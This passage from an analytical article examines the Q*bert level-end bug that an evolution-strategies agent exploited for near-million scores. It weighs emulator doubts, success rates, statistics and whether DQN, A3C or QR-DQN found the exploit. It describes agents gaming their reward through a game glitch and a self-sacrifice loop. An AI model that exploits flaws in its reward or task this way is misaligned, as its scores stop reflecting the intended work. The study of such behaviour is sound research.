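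For the first month, many players suspected that the bug came from the emulator, not the game. Atariboy found it hard to believe that a program had lost three lives, finished the pyramid on its fourth and triggered something nobody else had seen. He thought faulty emulation was more likely, and said he had seen Battlezone continue after his last life on a modern console that emulates the Atari. His tank could no longer take damage, but his score still went up. R.Cade and Tempest_2084 also suspected the emulator, and stephena added that the ALE relied on an old version of the Stella emulator, something like 3.x.

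The suspicion was reasonable, since an emulator can get a hardware detail wrong and create a fault that the original machine never had. Part of Atariboy's argument is weaker, though, because a search guided by score can stumble on an unlikely sequence of moves without a plan. One of the first users to comment in mckafka99's thread, jaybird3rd, thought the video looked like this kind of accidental discovery.

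Answering the question required a test on an original console. On 28 March 2018, gsampson35 announced in the same thread that someone had found the bug, and five days later he said he had posted a video of himself triggering it on his own machine. The Compendium credits a Glen Sampson, evidently the same person, alongside the three researchers and Scott Stilphen. It also reports that the sequence with the red Coily works the same way on a real cartridge and console as in Stella.

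The evidence comes from a few enthusiasts, but it is direct, and it rules out the emulator as the cause. It also gives some support to what Mr SQL and FujiSkunk remembered, because the same behavior can occur on the original hardware.

None of this applies to the arcade machine. Warren Davis, who programmed it, said on Twitter that the glitch was not present in the version he designed, according to CinemaBlend. This was firmer than his comment to BBC News. ChildOfCv's explanation, if correct, would account for the difference between the versions, because it depends on how the Atari program arranges its memory and on the pyramid having only six rows. The arcade pyramid has seven, so a Coily who moved down into row 7 would still be on the board.

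### How high could the score go?

The Verge, in a report carried by Slashdot, described "near infinite points". In the preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues link their figure of nearly a million points to the limit of 25,000 decision steps per game.

At that rate, the player gained about 40 points per step, or 600 per second at the console's normal speed. The glitch gave the equivalent of a full round bonus roughly every five seconds. If the researchers had stopped each game after five minutes, the same behaviour would have scored about 180,000 points at most. If they had doubled their actual time limit, it might have scored close to two million.

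The self-sacrifice loop earns points far more slowly. To reach a million points in the same 28 minutes, a player would need to kill 2,000 Coilys, more than one per second. That is impossible because every Coily first has to hatch from a purple ball at the bottom of the pyramid.

According to the Atari Compendium, the on-screen score counter starts again at 100,000. If that is right, the figure of nearly a million must come from the software that recorded the game, not from the display.

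The glitch can also end before time runs out. Q*bert can fall off the pyramid, as FujiSkunk's did, which would end the game for a player on the last life. He can also hop onto the remaining disc at the lower left. When he reaches the top, a black Coily appears among garbled graphics, the round resets and normal play resumes. The red Coily may also end the glitched round without the right pause.

A player who avoids all of these exits may be able to continue for as long as the console is on. If ChildOfCv is right about the countdown, the bonus phase would not end on its own. But the Freiburg games stopped after 28 minutes, and neither the researchers nor the players who repeated the trick report running it for hours.

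## How many runs found the bug?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues list three training runs of canonical ES on Q*bert in their main results. One run ended with a network that exploits the level-end bug, and that network triggered the bug in 8 of 30 evaluation runs.

Each entry in the table below gives one policy's mean score over thirty games, followed by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. OpenAI ES is again the Freiburg version.

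| Method and training time | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical ES, "1 hour" | 8,000 ± 0 | 6,625 ± 0 | 5,850 ± 0 |
| OpenAI ES, "1 hour" | 8,275 ± 0 | 1,400 ± 0 | 1,250 ± 0 |
| Canonical ES, "5 hours" | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 |
| OpenAI ES, "5 hours" | 12,775 ± 0 | 5,075 ± 0 | 4,300 ± 0 |

Each row is sorted by score, so the run that led after "1 hour" may not be the one that led after "5 hours". Nine of the twelve policies have a standard deviation of 0, which means that each one scored the same in all thirty games. The random delay at the start of the game therefore made no difference to their results, but it changed the score of the policy that found the bug by almost a million points.

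### Taking the mean apart

According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 22 of that policy's 30 games ended with a low score, while a game with the bug brought close to a million points. No single game scored close to the mean of 263,242. The mean and standard deviation are enough to estimate the typical score of each kind of game.

Suppose that the 8 games with the bug all scored H and the other 22 all scored L. Then

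mean = (8H + 22L) / 30

standard deviation = (H − L) · √(8/30 · 22/30) = 0.442 · (H − L)

A standard deviation of 433,050 requires a gap of about 979,300 points between H and L. For the mean to be 263,242, L must be about 2,100 and H about 981,400. Eight bug games also fits better than seven or nine. With seven, the other 23 games would have to average about 24,000 points, which is not a low score for this game. With nine, the other games would need a negative average.

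Some researchers divide by 29 instead of 30 when they calculate a standard deviation from thirty scores, which would change the two values to about 969,000 and 6,500. The Freiburg group divided by 30, as the middle canonical run shows. Q*bert scores are multiples of 25, so thirty of them can average 16,673.3 with so small a spread only if 28 games ended on 16,675 and two on 16,650. Dividing by 30 gives the published standard deviation of 6.2, while dividing by 29 gives 6.3.

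The failed games' average of 2,100 is well below the roughly 3,600 points earned by finishing the first pyramid, counting the bonus and the 21 cubes. Many of the failed games must therefore have ended before the first pyramid was complete, unless scores in the bug games varied widely. (If those scores had a standard deviation of 100,000, the average for the failed games would rise to about 4,000.) Early endings would fit the video that players discussed on AtariAge, in which the network throws away three lives and finishes the pyramid on its last. A network that plays this way has no life to spare if the start goes differently.

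In most of its games, the policy with the highest mean played worse than both the middle canonical run and the best run of OpenAI ES. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mark the difference between 263,242 and 12,775 as significant and count it among the nine comparisons that canonical ES won. But they used a Mann-Whitney U test, which compares ranks instead of means, and so measures whether one policy's games tend to beat the other's. With thirty games each, there are 900 possible pairs. If none of the failed games reached 12,775, canonical ES would win 8 × 30 = 240 pairs and lose 660, a significant difference in favour of OpenAI ES. Correcting this entry would change the tally from nine against seven to eight each.

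### How reliable is the trained network?

Eight successes in thirty games is a rate of 27%, but thirty games are a small sample. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 12% to 46%. It includes every rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of eight or more successes and at least a 2.5% chance of eight or fewer.

The many standard deviations of 0 suggest that only the number of idle steps at the start varied between games. The underlying rate would then be the share of these delays that lead to the bug. If each delay from one to thirty steps was equally likely, the interval corresponds to between 4 and 13 such delays. The network evidently follows a routine that works from only some starting points.

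The code repository gives the same count, probably from the same set of games as in the paper. In the description of *meta_pop*, liorfuks tells users to rerun the evaluation script until the bug appears and mentions that it appeared in 8 of 30 runs. At that rate, a user would need about four attempts on average. The description also links to a video of a game in which the network fails to exploit the bug, and labels the compilation of all the games as cherry-picked solutions.

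### How often does training find the bug?

The corresponding interval for 1 training run out of 3 is about 1% to 91%, so the data are compatible with a very wide range of rates. If only 1% of training runs found the bug, at least one run in a set of three would find it about 3% of the time. If 90% of runs found it, no more than one in a set of three would find it about 3% of the time.

The thirty evaluation runs don't narrow this range, because they all used the same weights, which came from one random starting point and one sequence of random noise. Pooling the ninety games played by the three canonical policies and reporting a rate of 8 in 90 would therefore be a mistake. That rate would look far more precise than 1 in 3, but all eight successes come from one training run that happened to find the bug.

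Even the wide interval is valid only if nobody picked the runs for their outcome. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested eight games and highlighted the most surprising result. They also compared six values for the number of copies kept per generation and chose 50, the value at which the bug appeared. They do not say whether the Q*bert score influenced this choice. Either kind of selection would tend to make 1 in 3 an overestimate.

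It could also be an underestimate. The published scores come from the final policies, so a run counts as a success only if its final weights still trigger the bug. The researchers do not report the scores of the altered copies that played during training. Some copies in the other two runs may have hit the bug without having a lasting effect on the run's weights.

The scores that the researchers recorded during training might not reveal this, because they come from only two games per generation, played with the unaltered weights. A network that triggers the bug in 27% of its games has a 54% chance of not triggering it in either game. Fuks and colleagues later evaluated the best policy found at any point in a run, so they would be more likely to count a discovery that was lost later in training.

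Short episodes of the glitch can go unnoticed in the final scores too. In the worst canonical run, the standard deviation of the scores was almost as large as their mean. With thirty games, no score can lie more than √29 (about 5.4) standard deviations above the mean, so no game in that run can have scored more than about 27,200 points. This rules out a game that stayed in the glitch until the time limit. But if Q*bert had fallen off the blinking pyramid after ten seconds, the glitch would have added only about 6,000 points, which would not stand out in these figures.

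The successful network was also surprisingly unreliable. If its noisy copies had triggered the bug as often as it did, about 213 of the 798 copies in each generation would have done so, more than enough to fill the top 50 places. Copies that triggered the bug from more starting delays would have had a better chance of a place, so reliability should have risen over the generations. Perhaps the run found the bug shortly before training ended, or the noise often stopped the copies from triggering it. The paper does not report when the bug first appeared.

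At the "1 hour" mark, which came after at most two hours of actual training, the best canonical policy scored exactly 8,000 in all thirty games and the other two scored less. The winning run must therefore have found the exploit in the remaining eight hours or so. If the researchers had stopped at OpenAI's training budget, they would have reported no bug in any of their three runs.

### Canonical ES against OpenAI ES

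The study's only controlled comparison on this question is between the two evolution strategies, which had the same network and training budget. None of the three final OpenAI ES policies scored more than 12,775 in any game, so none of them exploited the bug.

Canonical ES found the bug in one of three runs and OpenAI ES in none of three, which is no evidence of a difference between them. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the method had no effect. Only one of the six runs found the bug, so the split would be one against none whichever method that run used. The two-sided p-value is therefore 1, the highest possible. Even if OpenAI ES found the bug in a third of all training runs, a set of three runs would still miss it 30% of the time.

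Three runs per method were too few to settle the question. Even if all three canonical runs had found the bug and no OpenAI run had, the two-sided p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With fifteen runs per method, the p-value would be about 0.04 if five runs of one method and none of the other found the bug. Fuks and colleagues put a single run in the 2018 study at 4,000 processor hours, so thirty runs would take 120,000 hours, or twelve and a half days on the 400 processors that the Freiburg group used.

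The Q*bert results are consistent with canonical ES making better use of rare successes, but they are just as consistent with the two methods being equally likely to find the bug.

OpenAI's published Q*bert score is little evidence of how many runs found the bug. Salimans and colleagues reported 147.5 points after one hour, less than the value of six cubes, whereas the Freiburg version of their algorithm scored between 1,250 and 8,275 at the equivalent point. Fuks and colleagues note that OpenAI reported only one run of its method and that its figures may therefore be very noisy.

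### Other training runs

Canonical ES had more runs on Q*bert than those in the main results. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran it three times for each of the six parent sizes they compared (the parent size is the number of copies kept in each generation). That makes eighteen runs in total, assuming the three at size 50 are the ones in the main results.

The researchers plot the mean scores of these runs but don't give the values, and they describe only one policy that found the level-end bug. If no other run found it, the rate is 1 in 18, or about 6%, with an exact interval from 0.1% to 27%. This estimate is lower than 1 in 3, but it assumes that all six parent sizes were equally likely to succeed.

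The chart leaves some doubt about how many runs found the bug. Its vertical axis for Q*bert has two parts, one marked up to 50,000 and the other from 200,000 to 300,000, where the known bug run falls. None of the other scores in the table would need a scale up to 50,000. A second chart, which shows training progress only for parent size 50, is marked up to 20,000 in its lower part. So at least one run at another parent size probably had a mean in the tens of thousands.

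A mean of that size could have more than one cause. A single 981,400-point game with the bug would raise the average of thirty games by about 33,000, and two would raise it by about 65,000. A policy that triggered the bug only once or twice could therefore appear in the lower part of the chart. The self-sacrifice loop or ordinary good play could also earn tens of thousands of points without the bug. Telling these cases apart would require the thirty individual scores, which the paper does not include.

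Fuks and colleagues ran canonical ES again for a follow-up that appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2019, but they did not include Q*bert in the new runs. They kept the other seven games from the 2018 study and added Bank Heist and Phoenix. They do not explain why they dropped Q*bert.

Including Q*bert would have made their results harder to interpret, because they summarized the improvement across games with a geometric mean of ratios. In the 2018 results, the three canonical runs on Q*bert average about 95,000 points and the three OpenAI ES runs about 7,400, a ratio of almost 13 that comes mostly from one lucky run. In a geometric mean over ten games, one ratio of that size would produce an apparent improvement of 29% even if the other nine games showed no change. They reported an improvement of 32% after ten hours.

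Conti and colleagues included Q*bert in their search, but they used a version of OpenAI ES, so the number of canonical ES runs known to have found the bug remains one.

### Which run found the self-sacrifice loop?

The count is even less certain for the other exploit, the self-sacrifice loop. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attribute it to canonical ES but do not say which training run produced it, at which parent size, or in how many evaluation runs it worked. They write that canonical ES found reasonable Breakout solutions "for a few settings", which suggests that they looked at videos from several parent sizes, so the loop may not have come from any run in the table.

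The loop could belong to the middle canonical run. Its usual score of 16,675 would fit 33 Coilys at 500 points each and seven cubes at 25, but it would also fit four completed pyramids, worth about 14,500 points, plus a few bonuses. The loop could equally belong to one of the runs that seem to have averaged tens of thousands of points at another parent size. Without the video's score or a label for the policy, we can't calculate a success rate for this trick.

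## Did DQN and A3C really miss it?

The claim that DQN and A3C missed the bug is an inference from scores that other groups published. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained only two evolution strategies, and the only outside scores in their results table are OpenAI's for its own evolution strategy. Their study therefore doesn't show what a DQN or A3C player does at the end of the first pyramid.

Published scores partly fill this gap. A policy that stays in the glitch for a whole game scores close to a million points, so an ordinary average means the policy did not do this often. But the average could still include an occasional brief glitch, and it would not reveal exploits that a network found during training and later lost.

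### Who drew the contrast?

In the abstract of their preprint, Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that evolution strategies behave very differently from traditional reinforcement learning. They report that the strategies learn to exploit the environment and do much better on some games, but get stuck on others. The researchers call this a qualitative finding and base it on visual inspection of the solutions. They do not claim that DQN or A3C failed to find the Q*bert bug.

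The researchers came closer to that claim in remarks to The Register, a technology news site, quoted in Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q*bert*. They said they did not know the precise conditions for the bug, but it might appear only after play that seems suboptimal, such as wasting time or losing a life. If so, they said, it would be "extremely hard for standard RL" to find, because a program that learns from incremental rewards will favour strategies that bring rewards quickly.

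They also guessed that their own search had found the bug because one altered copy of the network ran into it, and the large weight given to that copy in the average slowly pulled the network towards it.

Some press coverage left out the "if". Geeks Are Sexy, a technology blog, reported that the bug was apparently "only found because" the program was not using reinforcement learning. The blog also wrongly wrote that evolution strategies explore every possible sequence of options. Canonical ES tries only 798 random variations of one network in each generation.

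Inverse and BBC News contrasted the two approaches without saying that DQN or A3C had missed anything. CIO Dive wrote that the Freiburg researchers had beaten reinforcement learning algorithms from a 2017 study. That study was OpenAI's, and its algorithm was another evolution strategy. CIO Dive's readers could easily conclude that someone had run the comparison with deep reinforcement learning.

### The original DQN

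*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) lists a Q*bert score of 13,117.3 for DQN, taken from earlier work. In the same table, a human player scores 13,455 and random play scores 163.9.

This average limits how often DQN can have used the bug in its test games. A game that stays in the glitch for 28 minutes earns about 981,400 points, as estimated from the Freiburg scores. Even if DQN had earned all its points in such games, they could make up only 1.3% of its test games. If each game were limited to five minutes, a bug game would earn at most about 180,000 points, and the share could be as high as 7%.

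Researchers usually report a network's best result from any point in training, which makes the low DQN score more informative. Dabney and colleagues describe the usual procedure. After every million frames, they freeze the network, let it play for 500,000 frames and record its average score. Training lasts 200 million frames, so each network gets 200 tests, and the highest average goes into the table. If the DQN score came from a similar procedure, regular use of the bug at any checkpoint would have raised it enormously, even if the network had lost the behaviour by the end of training.

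Mnih and colleagues give a lower DQN score of 4,589.8 in their A3C paper, also taken from earlier work. It comes from a test with "human starts", in which each game begins from a position a human player had reached. The score in the table by Dabney and colleagues comes from games that begin normally, after up to thirty idle steps. The large difference in scores suggests that the starting position matters a lot in Q*bert, although the two scores may also come from different networks.

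Few DQN training runs are available as evidence. Mnih and colleagues plot the average of five runs on each of five games, including Q*bert, and Dabney and colleagues plot the average of three runs. Neither paper mentions a run with an extraordinary Q*bert score. Even if all eight runs missed the bug, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of DQN runs that find it would extend to 37%.

So there is no published sign that the original DQN found the level-end bug, and it clearly did not exploit the bug regularly in the tests behind these scores. But the data would also fit an algorithm that finds the bug in one of every four or five training runs. Canonical ES succeeded in one of three runs, which is too few runs to show that it finds the bug more often than that.

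### The original A3C

Mnih and colleagues report three Q*bert scores for A3C. The standard network scored 13,752.3 after one day of training and 15,148.8 after four days. A version with a memory layer, which carries information from one decision to the next, scored 21,307.5 after four days.

These test games could last 30 minutes, long enough for the bug to produce about a million points. If A3C's average score of 21,307.5 came entirely from million-point games, those would be about 2% of the games played. A3C therefore did not use the bug regularly in these games either.

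But all three scores come from human starts, which makes them weaker evidence. The Freiburg network's routine often failed when only the number of idle steps changed, and starting a test game in the middle of a pyramid, or on a later one, disrupts such a routine much more. An A3C network could therefore have learned to trigger the bug from the normal start and still have gotten an ordinary score in this test.

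A separate experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. Mnih and colleagues trained A3C fifty times on each of five games, including Q*bert. Each run had its own random starting weights and a learning rate drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.01. The learning rate sets how large each correction to the weights is. The team did the same with three other algorithms that, like DQN, learn to predict the value of each action. Across the four algorithms, there were 200 training runs on Q*bert.

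The paper plots the results on a chart without listing the values, so it gives no exact figure for the highest score. According to the text, all runs within a wide range of learning rates reached good scores. It mentions no outliers, though one would have been hard to overlook. A network that triggered the bug as often as the Freiburg one would average more than 250,000 points, about twelve times the best A3C score in the paper's table.

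Another chart in the paper averages the learning curves of only the best five of the fifty runs. A run that exploited the bug would almost certainly have been among those five, and a score of 250,000 would have raised their average by about 50,000 points. Q*bert was also one of the six games on which Mnih and colleagues tuned A3C's settings before the main tests. Tuning involves looking for high scores, so they had another chance to notice an extreme one, but they don't report one.

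If none of the fifty runs found the bug, the exact 95% interval for A3C's rate of discovery is 0% to about 7%. The true upper limit is probably somewhat higher, because some of the fifty learning rates were presumably too high or too low for the network to play well, and those runs had little chance of completing the first pyramid.

Zero successes in fifty runs, compared with canonical ES's one in three, would be only weak statistical evidence of a difference. One run out of 53 would have found the bug, and the chance of it being one of the three ES runs by luck is 3/53, or 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold. If we count all eighteen canonical ES runs on Q*bert, including those with other parent sizes, and only one of them found the bug, the chance rises to 18/68, or 26%.

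Even a clear difference would not show that the learning algorithm was responsible, because the fifty A3C runs used a smaller network than the Freiburg study (256 units in the largest layer instead of 512) and a different amount of training. A3C probably found the bug rarely or never under the conditions that Mnih and colleagues tested, but nobody has shown that canonical ES would have done better under them.

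### A DQN variant with 572,510 points

In October 2017, four months before the Freiburg preprint, Dabney and colleagues reported an average Q*bert score of 572,510 for a variant of DQN, more than twice the best canonical ES policy's average of 263,242.

The variant is called QR-DQN, for quantile regression DQN. An ordinary DQN predicts one number for each action, while QR-DQN predicts 200, which together describe how the future reward could vary, from worst to best. QR-DQN still takes the action with the highest average.

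Each of the 200 numbers estimates one quantile, the value below which a certain share of outcomes falls. Suppose one of them is meant to have 90% of outcomes below it. In the basic version of the method, the program compares this estimate with each new target and corrects it as follows:

- If the target is higher, the estimate goes up by 0.9 × α.
- If the target is lower, the estimate goes down by 0.1 × α.

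Here α is the learning rate. Upward steps are nine times as large as downward ones, so the two balance when nine out of ten targets are below the estimate.

Dabney and colleagues tested two versions. QR-DQN-0 uses the strict form of this rule, in which the size of the error doesn't affect the size of the correction. QR-DQN-1 makes smaller corrections when the error is small. The rest of the algorithm is close to the original DQN, but it has a larger output layer, uses a different standard optimizer and takes fewer random actions late in training.

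| Player | Q*bert score |
|---|---|
| Human | 13,455 |
| DQN | 13,117.3 |
| C51 | 23,784 |
| QR-DQN-0 | 26,646 |
| QR-DQN-1 | 572,510 |

C51, an earlier algorithm, also predicts a range of outcomes, but by assigning probabilities to a fixed grid of values. C51 and QR-DQN-0 both scored about twice as much as DQN, while QR-DQN-1 scored 21 times as much as QR-DQN-0. That is the largest ratio between the two QR-DQN versions in any of the 57 games, excluding games where one of them scored zero. The next largest is in Berzerk, where QR-DQN-0 scored 11 times as much as QR-DQN-1.

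A gap this large between two nearly identical algorithms suggests that one of them found something specific in the game, because gradual improvement in ordinary play would more likely have produced closer scores. The Berzerk result is a reason for caution, though, since large gaps evidently occur in other games too.

Dabney and colleagues do not comment on the Q*bert score, although it visibly affects their overall results. They convert each score to a percentage, with random play at 0% and the human player at 100%, and then average over all the games. QR-DQN-1's 572,510 points on Q*bert become about 4,300%. Its overall mean is 915%, compared with 881% for QR-DQN-0. If QR-DQN-1 had scored the same as QR-DQN-0 on Q*bert, its mean would have been about 843%, and QR-DQN-0 would have ranked higher.

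QR-DQN-1's 572,510 is also a peak, the best result from 200 tests during training. Each test lasts 500,000 frames, and four 30-minute games take up 432,000 of them. If QR-DQN-1's high-scoring games were that long, its average may come from only a handful of games. The Freiburg scores come from thirty games with the final policy, so 263,242 and 572,510 are not directly comparable.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that bugs in one game allowed canonical ES to reach "unprecedented high scores", but the earlier score still shows that the average ES score was not unprecedented. A single game with nearly a million points may have been, but we can't tell because Dabney and colleagues do not publish the scores of individual games.

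### What a very high score can mean

DeepMind later also reported very high Q*bert scores for other deep reinforcement learning systems. Ape-X, which trains a DQN on experience from many copies of the game, reached 302,391. IMPALA, a relative of A3C that spreads the work over many machines, reached 351,200. R2D2, which adds memory to a system like Ape-X, reached 408,850, and its successor Agent57 reached 580,328. MuZero, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan, scored only 72,276.

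Any of these scores could come from the level-end bug, the self-sacrifice loop or long and skilful ordinary play, perhaps helped by the mid-air jumps through enemies described in mckafka99's thread. But these methods earn points at very different rates, so we can estimate what each score would require.

The table assumes that every game lasts 30 minutes. It counts 600 points per second for the level-end bug, 500 points for each Coily, and 3,625 points for each pyramid (the bonus and 21 cubes).

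| Agent | Score | Time in the level-end bug | Ordinary play | Self-sacrifice loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 72,276 | 2 minutes | a pyramid every 90 s | a Coily every 12 s |
| Ape-X | 302,391 | 8 minutes | a pyramid every 22 s | a Coily every 3.0 s |
| IMPALA | 351,200 | 10 minutes | a pyramid every 19 s | a Coily every 2.6 s |
| R2D2 | 408,850 | 11 minutes | a pyramid every 16 s | a Coily every 2.2 s |
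| QR-DQN-1 | 572,510 | 16 minutes | a pyramid every 11 s | a Coily every 1.6 s |
| Agent57 | 580,328 | 16 minutes | a pyramid every 11 s | a Coily every 1.6 s |

The self-sacrifice loop is a poor explanation for the five highest scores, since a new Coily can hardly hatch and chase the player every two or three seconds for half an hour. MuZero's score would require only one every 12 seconds, which might be possible, so the loop could explain that score.

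Ordinary play is harder to rule out. A pyramid every 22 seconds may be possible for a player that makes almost no mistakes. A pyramid every 11 seconds looks much less plausible, because the player has to land on all 21 cubes (twice on each in some levels) and then wait for the bonus. If QR-DQN-1 also killed one Coily and one Sam on every pyramid, it would need to finish a pyramid only about every 14 seconds. Whether this is possible depends on how fast Q*bert can hop in the Atari version, which someone could measure in an emulator.

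The level-end bug could produce all of these scores. QR-DQN-1 would reach its score if about half its games stayed in the glitch for the full 30 minutes and the rest went normally. But the glitch earns points so quickly that it could explain almost any high score, so a good fit is not strong evidence that the agents used it. They could also have used another exploit that nobody has described.

The scores also do not rise steadily from older systems to newer ones. MuZero came after R2D2 but scored less than a fifth as much on Q*bert. This could be because a few training runs found an exploit and others did not, but it could equally reflect the many other differences between the two systems.

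For QR-DQN-1 and Agent57, an exploit seems more likely than ordinary play, and the level-end bug is the most likely one. The scores of Ape-X, IMPALA and R2D2 are consistent with either explanation. A video of one high-scoring game, or a log of its score over time, would be enough to distinguish them. In ordinary play, points come in bursts as each pyramid is completed, while in the glitch they would keep coming for minutes without a new pyramid.

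Until someone publishes such a record, the claim that deep reinforcement learning in general missed the bug has no good support. The claim was doubtful even when the Freiburg preprint appeared, because QR-DQN, a close relative of DQN, already had a reported score that is hard to explain without an exploit. But it is also too early to say that QR-DQN found the bug first.

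## Was the bug hard to trigger, or did other agents rarely get near it?

There are three possible explanations for why the published scores of the original DQN and A3C show no sign of the level-end bug. Agents may often reach the right situation but almost never make the moves that trigger the bug. They may seldom reach that situation, even though the bug is fairly easy to trigger from there. Or they may trigger the bug now and then, but training doesn't make them do it more often.

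Each explanation says that a different factor in this product is small:

chance that a game teaches the exploit = P(reach the situation) × P(trigger the bug from there) × P(training reinforces it)

A final score depends on both how often a player reaches the right situation and how often it triggers the bug from there. Starting a player directly in that situation would help tell the two explanations apart, because the player should still usually miss the bug if it is hard to trigger.

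| Explanation | Ordinary games | Games started in the right situation | Further training from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The player often gets there | Almost no triggers | Almost nothing to learn from |
| Unvisited | The player rarely gets there | Frequent triggers | The bug becomes a habit |
| Unrewarding | The player gets there and sometimes triggers the bug | Some triggers | No increase |

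Triggering the bug probably takes more than finishing the pyramid. The accounts from AtariAge suggest that Q*bert must be low on the board with Coily close above him when the last cube changes color, and that a short pause and then a hop must follow.

### How often do other players finish the first pyramid?

A player who has finished the first pyramid has at least about 3,600 points, so average scores roughly indicate how often a player gets that far. Machado and colleagues trained DQN five times on Q*bert and reported the average score over the last 100 games at four stages of training.

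| Training so far | Average score | Equivalent in finished pyramids |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million frames | 675 | 0.2 |
| 50 million frames | 3,142 | 0.9 |
| 100 million frames | 7,585 | 2.1 |
| 200 million frames | 9,876 | 2.7 |

Early in training, DQN rarely finished a pyramid. In the second half of training, it probably finished the first pyramid in most games. If an average game lasted 5,000 frames (83 seconds), that half contained about 20,000 games. If 1% of them had triggered the bug, DQN would have encountered it about 200 times.

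A trained DQN therefore often finished the first pyramid. "Unvisited" can only be right in the narrower sense that the agent seldom did so with Coily in the right place.

Some policies trained with evolution strategies also didn't get near the bug in testing. At the "1 hour" mark, one of the three Freiburg runs of OpenAI ES scored 1,400 points in every test game and another scored 1,250 in every game, so those two policies never finished a pyramid.

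An experiment with planted bugs shows both obstacles. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) reports how often different players found the bugs in 1,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man and of CartPole, a task in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart. A player that moved at random rarely found any, partly because it lost too soon to reach them. CartPole had one bug on the left and one on the right. Any player who drifted to one side was likely to find one, but even a person had difficulty reaching both in one game, because the pole tended to tip over on the way back.

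### How much practice did each method get?

Canonical ES trained on far more frames than DQN. Even its "1 hour" runs could use up to a billion frames, while DQN experiments usually stop at 200 million, which Machado and colleagues equate to about 38 days of play. Salimans and colleagues report that A3C's one-day results used 320 million frames.

If every game has the same small chance p of setting off the bug, the chance of at least one success in n games is

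1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table again assumes 5,000 frames per game. The figure for four days of A3C assumes that training continued at the first day's speed. The figure for the full canonical ES run assumes that the run reached a billion frames after about two of its ten hours.

| Training | Games | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 200 million frames | 40,000 | 33% | 4% |
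| A3C, one day | 64,000 | 47% | 6% |
| Canonical ES, "1 hour" | 200,000 | 86% | 18% |
| A3C, four days | 256,000 | 92% | 23% |
| Canonical ES, full run | 1,000,000 | over 99% | 63% |

If the bug occurs rarely enough, a difference in the amount of training alone could explain why one method found it and another did not. But this explanation doesn't distinguish between a bug that is hard to trigger and one that agents rarely get near, because the probability of finding the bug combines the chance of reaching the right situation with the chance of triggering the bug there.

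The real p also changes during training. A network with random weights has almost no chance of finishing a pyramid, while a network that plays well may have learned a route that avoids the bug.

Two comparisons suggest that the amount of training is not the whole explanation. None of the three canonical ES policies showed the bug at the "1 hour" mark, when they had received up to five times DQN's usual training. Four days of A3C training probably used more frames than that, but its published score, which comes from human starts, shows no sign of the bug.

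### Does it matter where the randomness enters?

DQN and A3C explore by varying single actions. Machado and colleagues lowered DQN's share of random actions from 100% to 1% over the first million frames, while the 2013 version lowered it only to 10%. Canonical ES changes the network's weights once and keeps them for a whole game, so a changed network that tends to pause when the cubes flash will do so every time.

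Suppose the trigger requires three idle steps followed by one particular hop, and DQN's policy would choose a different action at each step. With six possible actions and 10% random moves, the chance of making each required move is 1 in 60, and the chance of making all four in a row is (1/60)⁴, or about 1 in 13 million. At 1% random moves, the chance is 10,000 times smaller. An altered ES copy whose policy happens to choose those four actions would make them without relying on random moves.

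This calculation makes the bug look very hard for DQN to trigger, but it relies on the policy always favouring the wrong actions. In ordinary play, the joystick has little effect while the game is adding the round bonus, so training does little to make one action more likely than another. A3C's extra term for spreading out the probabilities should push all six actions towards equal probability. The player would then choose the four actions with probability (1/6)⁴, or about once in 1,300 finished pyramids. An A3C player finishes many thousands of pyramids during training, so it should make these moves repeatedly, but the bug will still not appear if Coily is rarely in the right place at the time.

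Action noise could also keep A3C away from that place. As Machado and colleagues point out, one wrong action in Q*bert can send the player off the pyramid and cost a life. A3C estimates the value of a position from its own play, including random moves, so its training should favor leaving the bottom row quickly, especially with Coily just above. DQN's estimates assume the best next action, so this risk should affect them less. Canonical ES adds no random actions, so it can stay near the edge without this danger. This reasoning supports the explanation that A3C rarely got near the bug, though nobody seems to have measured how much time these agents spend near the edge.

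There is some evidence that noise in the weights produces different behaviour. Salimans and colleagues used OpenAI ES to train a simulated humanoid robot to walk, and it learned unusual gaits, such as walking sideways or backwards. They never observed these gaits with TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. But this is one result from a very different task. OpenAI ES also adds noise to the weights, and it did not find the bug in any of its three runs in the Freiburg study.

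The conference version by Chrabaszcz and colleagues mentions a 2017 proposal by Plappert and colleagues to add noise to the weights in reinforcement learning. Comparing a DQN that has noise in its weights with an ordinary one on Q*bert would show whether the type of noise matters.

### Would reward clipping hide the bug?

During training, DQN clips rewards to the range from −1 to 1, while canonical ES counted all points at full value. Clipping changes what a player learns. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) give the example of Bowling, where players trained on clipped rewards learn to avoid strikes. Ten strikes in a row bring one reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the player earns more reward by knocking down the pins one by one.

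The level-end bug gives points steadily in smaller amounts, averaging about 40 per decision step. If every step brings some points, the player receives a clipped reward of 1 at each step.

To compare this with ordinary play, suppose a fast player finishes a pyramid every 20 seconds, or 300 steps. The player receives 21 rewards for the cubes, plus a 3,100-point bonus added in one or more increments. The number of clipped rewards depends on the size of each increment, which the Freiburg paper does not report. The table therefore shows the average discounted value of future rewards for three increment sizes. At the discount used, 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 on every step has a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

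| Points per bonus payment | Ordinary play | Level-end bug |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33 | 100 |
| 100 | 17 | 40 |
| 500 | 9 | 8 |

With clipped rewards, the bug is worth more than ordinary play as long as each award is below about 420 points. Larger awards would hardly fit the rapid, constant scoring that the researchers describe. Clipping alone would therefore not make the level-end bug less rewarding than ordinary play for an agent that had found it.

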